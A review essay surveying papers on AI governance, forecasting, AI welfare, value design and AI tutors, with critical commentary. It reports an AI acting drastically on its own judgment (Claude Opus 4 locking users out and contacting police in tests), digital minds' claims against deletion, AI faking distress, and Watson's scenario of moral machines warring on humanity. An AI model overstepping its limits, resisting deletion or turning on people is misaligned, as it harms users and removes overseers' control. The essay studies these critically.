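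Teams of language-model agents now fail in more ordinary ways. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from breakdowns between agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests with cooperative games in which agents did well when the common knowledge was clear but struggled when they had to work out what others were thinking. All these agents were on the same side, so the results bear on Manheim's coordination failures, not the three hostile kinds. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studied AI teams pursuing business goals, and the finding in its title is the most worrying one for Carlson's and Yamakawa's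 plans.

### How a safety law gets its chance

Manheim hoped that governments might act on these problems before a catastrophe forced them to. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, ask what happens to a safety proposal once it reaches a government. They propose a field called "AI policymaking strategy", which would study how governments make policy and what this implies for designing proposals, campaigning for them and choosing research topics. They apply it to Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny and argue that, even if the idea were sound, the legislature might not pass it in a workable form, and its surveillance might later spread beyond its original purpose.

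Perry and Uuk use the political scientist Theodore Lowi's division of policies into four types, each of which provokes a different kind of political fight.

| Type | What it does | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Restricts or rewards behaviour | Compulsory seat belts | Safety standards |
| Distributive | Spends general tax money on a project that benefits one group | A dam | Grants for safety research |
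| Redistributive | Shifts wealth across society | Welfare | A basic income for people whose jobs AI takes |
| Constituency | Changes the structure or rules of government | A new agency | An AI advisory body |

They expect that a basic income would divide a whole country, while safety standards would mainly concern regulators, experts and businesses. It may therefore make sense to start with policies that require less political capital or that make later policies easier to pass.

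Perry and Uuk use the multiple streams framework to explain when a proposal can get onto the government's agenda. In the problem stream, people come to find some condition intolerable, often after a shocking event, and expect the government to fix it. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure groups and changes of government. In the policy stream, proposals compete, and most fail because they are unworkable, too expensive or conflict with prevailing values. When the three streams come together, a "policy window" opens, and an advocate with a proposal ready can get it onto the agenda. The window may soon close. Bill Clinton campaigned on health reform in 1992, but the opportunity ended when the bill failed.

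The model assumes that busy politicians often have no settled view, so a great deal depends on how advocates present an issue. Perry and Uuk call this manipulation. They note that campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press for "armed quadcopters" and a lot for "slaughterbots". They ask how such tactics will affect the field in the long run, but don't answer the question. It matters because people who warn of dangers that nobody has yet seen need officials to trust them.

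### California's two bills

This report applies Perry and Uuk's model to California's two attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, both of which came after their paper. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly independent audits. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

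The problem stream hardly changed, since no AI disaster struck California between the two bills. The policy stream changed most. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended much of what went into SB 53. The politics stream also became a little more favorable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have restricted state AI laws.

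The model fits this history fairly well, but a simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, with no mandate for audits or a means of shutdown. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost. But the main duties in SB 53 also fall only on big companies with very large models, which suggests that the burden of the rules mattered more than the criteria for applying them.

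Both bills are regulatory, so Lowi's types do not distinguish them. SB 1047 did not remain a matter only for experts and businesses, as more than a hundred Hollywood figures publicly urged Newsom to sign it. Unlike Clinton's health reform, the failed bill led to a successful one within a year. A defeat may therefore help advocates if it produces a better proposal.

Perry and Uuk acknowledge that their paper is only a broad overview, and it ends with 37 bullet points of questions for others to answer. They also note that critics reject the division of policymaking into neat stages because it does not explain what causes what. For this special issue, the paper's most important limit is that it considers federal republics and leaves out international governance, since a model of how California passes a law cannot explain how the United States and China might agree on one.

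Uuk went on to work on European AI policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and to write a newsletter on the EU's AI Act. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2025 review of AI risks by Uuk and others. None of this shows that policymakers adopted the 2019 framework.

### Mapping the routes to transformative AI

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. If laws take that long, governments need some idea of what is coming and when. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) sets out a way to forecast this. Transformative AI here means AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or people's quality of life, whether or not they match human intelligence.

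Gruetzemacher objects to forecasts that consist only of a date, because planners also need to know which technologies will come first and what they depend on. Dates from surveys are also unreliable. In one survey that Gruetzemacher cites, AI researchers gave a median of 45 years until machines reached human level, but 120 years until they could do every human job. Even "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, do no better than chance when predicting more than five years ahead.

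Gruetzemacher's alternative, judgmental distillation mapping, works as follows:

1. A team of forecasters collects historical data, existing forecasts and scenarios.
2. In repeated interviews and questionnaires, experts comment on this material and on how the technologies depend on one another.
3. The team distils the answers into a map of roughly 6 to 30 technologies, with arrows showing which ones lead to which and how strongly.
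4. For the earliest technologies on the map, forecasters estimate the probability of each arrival date. They can use prediction markets, superforecasters or the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the replies.
5. A computer draws random dates from these estimates many times over and follows the arrows, which gives a spread of dates for the later technologies.

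A made-up example, not from the paper, shows what the map adds. Suppose technologies A and B will each arrive in 2, 4 or 6 years, with equal and independent chances, and C will arrive one year after both are available. C has to wait for the slower of the two, which arrives in year 2 with probability 1/9, year 4 with probability 3/9 and year 6 with probability 5/9. That wait averages 44/9 years, so C takes about 5.9 years on average. If C needed only A, or if A and B always arrived together, the average would be 5 years, which is the 4-year average for each technology plus the extra year. The experts must therefore judge how the technologies are linked as well as when each will come.

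The method needs many experts from different fields, a team of skilled forecasters to prepare questions for each expert, and a long period of work, perhaps repeated every year. Gruetzemacher suggested testing it with predictions one to three years ahead, so confirming that it works would take about three years. In 2019 the only map was a hypothetical one with random inputs. No forecast using the full method seems to have been published since.

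Gruetzemacher did pursue other parts of the framework. The 2019 paper called for a research agenda for the field, and Gruetzemacher, Manheim and three others used the Delphi method to produce one in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2021). The experts they consulted tended to find statistical methods more promising and judgement-based techniques a useful supplement, which is some evidence against putting expert judgement at the centre. The framework also included a role-playing game about AI strategy, and Gruetzemacher later co-wrote a study of 43 sessions of such a game, *Intelligence Rising*.

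### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The best-known forecasts of recent years rely more on measured trends than Gruetzemacher proposed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would reach a little over 7 hours by November 2026. METR had already measured longer horizons by early 2026, with a recent doubling time of roughly four months, so the extrapolation was too low.

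This partly vindicates forecasting from trends. Gruetzemacher doubted that a single trend would stay reliable for long, and argued that the rapid growth in computing for AI training would become unaffordable. The paper is also careless with that trend, giving its doubling time as 3.5 months in the text and 18 months in a table, which imply elevenfold and 1.6-fold growth a year. Still, a time horizon has the weakness that Gruetzemacher saw in dates alone. It measures how long a software task AI can handle, but doesn't show lawmakers which jobs or weapons will change first.

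*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, comes closer to Gruetzemacher's combination of methods, though nothing indicates that they took the idea from the 2019 paper. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, with two endings that depend on whether the leading developer slows down. The team drew on simulations, trends, role-playing exercises and expert comments. Such a story can help officials see where they would face decisions, but every added detail makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but the midpoint of their estimates was somewhat later, which readers can easily miss because of the title.

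## Four papers on values, AI welfare and schools

In *Towards AI Welfare Science and Policies*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2018) consider what people may do to AI and propose a science of AI welfare modelled on animal welfare science. The paper came out on 27 December 2018, just ahead of the rest of the issue.

### Two interests of a digital mind

Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that every sentient being, meaning any being with subjective experiences such as pain, matters morally for its own sake. Such beings could include digital minds such as AI systems, characters in simulations and uploaded human minds. They leave open whether digital minds can suffer, but argue that the probability is above zero, that most minds that ever exist may be digital, and that people have often recognised moral wrongs late, as with slavery and cruelty to animals. They also give a selfish reason to treat digital minds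 well, which is that a powerful AI might take revenge for the mistreatment of itself or of weaker systems.

A probability above zero is a very low bar, because hardly anyone can be certain that a thermostat feels nothing. Deciding how much to spend on AI welfare requires a rough idea of how likely the suffering is and what protection would cost, and the paper estimates neither.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy concentrate on two interests, avoiding suffering and having a choice about deletion. They would rather prevent suffering than treat it, and expected prevention to be easier in software than in animals because few sentient digital minds existed, if any, and programmers could adjust code they had written themselves. The second reason is much weaker now because developers train their most capable models instead of writing them line by line, so nobody could simply find the code for pain and remove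 it.

If prevention fails, researchers need a way to measure suffering. Doctors usually ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, but for small children and people with advanced dementia they use scales based on behaviour. Animal welfare scientists also observe behaviour and physical signs, and must work out which ones to use for each species. In a preference test, for example, they let an animal choose between options to learn what it seeks and avoids.

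Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest offering an AI system several activities that all serve its goal, or are all unrelated to it, and recording which ones it picks. Otherwise its choice might show only which activity serves the goal. They also suggest collecting data now on how AI systems run, in case researchers later find a sign of suffering in the data.

They admit that all this may fail. Digital minds could differ so much that a sign of distress in one would not indicate distress in another. Researchers cannot independently confirm that a sign reflects suffering, and an AI could fake distress if that served its goals.

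Ziesche and Yampolskiy recommend that nobody delete a sentient digital mind against its interest, and that someone delete a mind that wants to be deleted but cannot do it alone. The first rule could be ruinously expensive. If a mind and all its copies each copy themselves once a day, there will be more than a billion of them after 30 days, each with a claim to keep running. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recognise this. They also distinguish between switching a mind off while keeping its code and history, so that it could be restarted, and destroying both. A right to be stored would cost far less than a right to run, and would leave room for safety measures such as Yamakawa's emergency shutdowns.

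The plan is weakest on enforcement. Ziesche and Yampolskiy doubt that humans could make powerful AI systems treat other digital minds well, and conclude that a friendly superintelligence, perhaps acting as a singleton, would be better able to do so. They therefore want alignment research to cover the interests of all sentient digital minds as well as those of humans. But this makes the welfare of digital minds depend on solving alignment first. Any minds that suffer before then would have to rely on the human policies they consider too weak.

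### AI welfare becomes company policy

Ziesche and Yampolskiy expected opponents to point to the lack of evidence that digital minds feel anything. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Long and colleagues, companies had apparently spent most of the previous decade treating AI welfare as imaginary or as a matter for the far future. The report helped to change that. It argued that there is "a realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, meaning roughly that they can set and pursue goals of their own. This is a stronger claim than saying that the probability is above zero. The report asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies.

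Many experts are at least open to the idea that machines could be conscious. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* cites a survey of members of a scientific association for the study of consciousness, in which 67% said that machines definitely or probably could be. In another survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious. Neither figure is strong evidence about the systems that companies sell today.

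Anthropic went furthest in practice. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the 2024 report, joined the company to work on AI welfare. In 2025 Anthropic published research on the welfare of its Claude 4 models and gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on them.

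This is close to switching a mind off and keeping its code, but it does not keep the mind's history, because one set of weights is used in millions of separate conversations. Anthropic's promise protects the model, if that is the being that matters, but if each conversation is a separate being, it protects almost none of them.

Researchers have also begun to run tests like those the 2018 paper imagined. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or insults. The model first toured all four rooms, then chose where to go and what to read. In some runs the researchers added costs and rewards to see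 whether these changed its choices.

The models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. A second experiment used a questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The models' answers changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung say they are unsure whether they measured welfare at all.

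Their case assumes that when several measures agree, they are probably tracking the same thing. This works best when the measures are independent, and here they may not be. A model may have learned from the same human writing both to say it enjoys philosophy and to pick the philosophy room, even if it has no welfare. Ziesche and Yampolskiy assumed that digital minds, like animals, would mostly be unable to tell people how they felt. Language models can describe feelings fluently, but nobody knows whether the descriptions are true.

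Ziesche and Yampolskiy wanted to protect minds that feel, while Tagliabue and Dung test preferences and leave open how these relate to consciousness. Among the sceptics, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, even consistent choices would not show that a chatbot can suffer. But someone who thinks that a being fares well simply by getting what it wants could accept Seth's view and still care about a model's preferences.

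Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected in the same year that research on AI welfare is premature and dangerous because it encourages people to believe that chatbots are conscious. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees serious harm both in treating a conscious system as a tool and in granting moral status to one that feels nothing. That is a good reason to prefer cheap measures, such as storing weights, while the evidence is this thin.

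The 2018 paper had little visible influence on these developments. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* does not cite it, Tagliabue and Dung do not mention it in their review of earlier work, and nothing indicates that Anthropic drew on it. Some later writing on AI welfare cites it as an early link between that subject and animal welfare science. Ziesche and Yampolskiy returned to digital minds in a 2025 book, *Considerations on the AI Endgame*.

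### Finding values that rival groups share

The people who build, regulate and use AI disagree on many questions of value, including whether AI systems deserve protection. Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, suggests bringing these groups together by finding values they already share and designing AI around them. Umbrello deliberately limits the paper to present and near-future systems, leaving superintelligence aside.

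Value sensitive design grew out of research on human–computer interaction in the early 1990s and combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and how to handle conflicts between them. In the empirical part, they interview and observe the people affected. In the technical part, they examine which values the technology supports or hinders and how to build the chosen values into it. For a system that reads X-rays, designers might identify privacy as a value, ask patients which uses of their scans they would accept, and then check whether the system can work without storing names.

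Umbrello connects values to engineering through a hierarchy with values at the top, norms (rules for a particular context) in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can work down from a value or up from a requirement to the value behind it. For example, they can trace a requirement that training data cover different groups of people to the value of diversity.

The test case was the UK House of Lords committee on AI, which began work in June 2017 and reported in April 2018. Umbrello read its 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies, noting each value that a witness named or that a norm or requirement implied. Twelve values emerged. Transparency came first, with support in 146 reports, followed by control with 141 and data privacy with 127. (The paper's main table gives privacy only 33, but its chart gives 127, which fits the ranking in the text.)

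Academics and non-profits supported control more often than transparency, in 100 reports against 89, while companies and government bodies supported transparency more often, in 57 against 41. The counts depend on one reader's judgement of which value a passage implied, and Umbrello acknowledges that the witnesses were experts rather than a fair sample of everyone AI affects.

More importantly, the counts show how many witnesses supported a value but not what they would give up for it. Witnesses also used "transparency" for several different demands. Chris Reed, a law professor, told the committee that it could mean explaining in advance how a system makes decisions, or testing the system afterwards to find out. Requiring an explanation in advance could rule out many useful systems that nobody can explain, whereas requiring only later testing could allow them. Two witnesses could therefore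 both support transparency but disagree about whether a hospital may use a particular system.

Values can also conflict. To explain why its system refused a loan, a bank might have to reveal data about other customers, so transparency can conflict with privacy. Umbrello calls such cases "moral overload", a term from the design literature, and says the method makes them explicit. That is useful, but the paper gives no rule for resolving them. Umbrello also concedes that value sensitive design offers no clear way to embed values in a product, and the paper leaves out the technical investigation, where many of the hard choices would arise.

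Rival AI developers may find it harder to trust each other to keep an agreement than to agree on values. The companies whose heads backed a slowdown in September 2026 each still had a reason not to slow down alone. Value sensitive design could help them write a common safety standard, but each would also need some assurance that the others were following it.

Umbrello continued this work with the philosopher Ibo van de Poel in a 2021 article, *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles*. They argued that designers must keep checking an AI system's values after release because a system that learns may change. This addresses one weakness of the 2019 paper, which focuses on getting the values right during design.

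### A machine with stricter morals than ours

Watson (2019), in *The Supermoral Singularity*, takes the possibility of such change much further. In this short opinion piece, a machine that starts with ordinary human morals improves on them until it turns against human wrongdoing. The argument has six steps:

1. People will give autonomous machines moral rules, drawn from their own society.
2. Those rules contradict one another. Societies condemn violence, for example, but also start it.
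3. A machine that notices the contradictions will replace its rules with more consistent ones, because it will regard keeping an inferior morality as evil.
4. It will also feel bound to enlighten other machines, so the new morality will spread quickly to all of them.
5. By the new standard, much normal human behaviour is a serious wrong. A machine that regards taxation as theft might consider armed revolt justified, and one that gives animals the same rights as a baby would see almost everyone as a threat.
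6. The machines will therefore try to force people to improve, people will resist, and humanity may lose the resulting war.

Watson's machine does harm because it cares about right and wrong. This sets it apart from an AI with a bad goal, such as a system that a terrorist has told to kill, and from an indifferent AI, such as a paperclip maker that uses up resources people need. Giving Watson's machine a stronger conscience would make it more dangerous, though that might seem the obvious remedy for the other two.

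Watson adds that an amoral machine would probably act alone, like a sociopath, while moral machines would band together. The first claim is doubtful, because pricing programs can collude without any morals.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also its weakest. A machine that finds a contradiction in its rules must drop some part of them, but the contradiction doesn't show which part. Suppose it believes that killing a being with a baby's moral standing is wrong, that pigs have this standing, and that people may kill pigs for food. Dropping any one of the three beliefs removes the contradiction. The machine could defend pigs or decide that they matter less than babies, and logic alone gives it no reason to prefer either. Different machines might also make different choices, which would undermine the fourth step.

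A stricter morality need not be more violent either. Watson lists starting violence among the inconsistencies in human morals, so a machine that corrected this inconsistency would refuse to start a war. Watson could reply that a machine that sees taxation as force would regard its revolt as self-defence. But then whether it revolts depends on how it defines force, and becoming more consistent does not settle that. Carlson's rule against force and fraud would have the same problem.

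Today's language models also show little of the drive for consistency that Watson assumes. The models Tagliabue and Dung tested answered the same question about their own wellbeing differently when only the form of the prompt changed. Future systems may reason about their values more carefully, but Watson gives no reason to think they must.

A weaker version of the worry has some support. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4 was given access to computer systems, told to take initiative and shown evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking the users out or emailing the press and the police. An AI that did this on mistaken evidence could ruin an innocent person, even if its morals had not changed.

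Watson's later paper with Ali Hessami, *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), describes 32 ways AI systems can go wrong, in the style of a manual of mental disorders. One is an excessively rigid conscience. In another, a system invents new values and discards human limits as obsolete, which is close to the danger in the 2019 paper.

### Checking on five AI tutors

*Future-Ready Strategic Oversight of Multiple Artificial Superintelligence-Enabled Adaptive Learning Systems* (How, 2019) presents a way for schools to compare AI tutors from different suppliers without seeing the suppliers' secret algorithms. Its example has five schools, each with a different mathematics tutor and 20 students aged 13 or 14. The data are synthetic, so the results do not describe real students or products.

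How feeds the students' test scores, their progress with the tutor and a survey of factors such as motivation into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, with probabilities for how each one depends on others. It allows a teacher to reason backwards from a result by Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis, such as "this student is good at polynomials", and E is evidence, such as a high mark in the final paper test. In the first school, 15% of students scored high in polynomials. When How sets the network to assume that everyone did well in the final test, the figure rises to 37%. How takes this as a hint that the tutor should make it easier to score high in that topic.

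The hint is weak, even for invented data. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that 62% of the students who were good at polynomials did well in the final test, compared with 25% of the whole class. In a class of 20, that is about two of the three students who were good at polynomials. Easier questions would not necessarily help, since able students may do well in both polynomials and the final test. "How does" warns that the results are suggestive and apply only to this model.

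The paper has little bearing on superintelligence. How suggests that some AI tutors may already count as superintelligent because they can teach any number of students around the clock, but doing one task tirelessly falls far short of superintelligence. The method also needs honest data from the systems it examines, which a superintelligence might not supply. The final test on paper is the most useful safeguard in the design, because teachers set and mark it outside the tutor's control.

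In 2020, How and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to access to banking, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Predictive Insights for Advancing Financial Inclusion*, published in the same journal. Their article used the method to study development economics rather than superintelligence.
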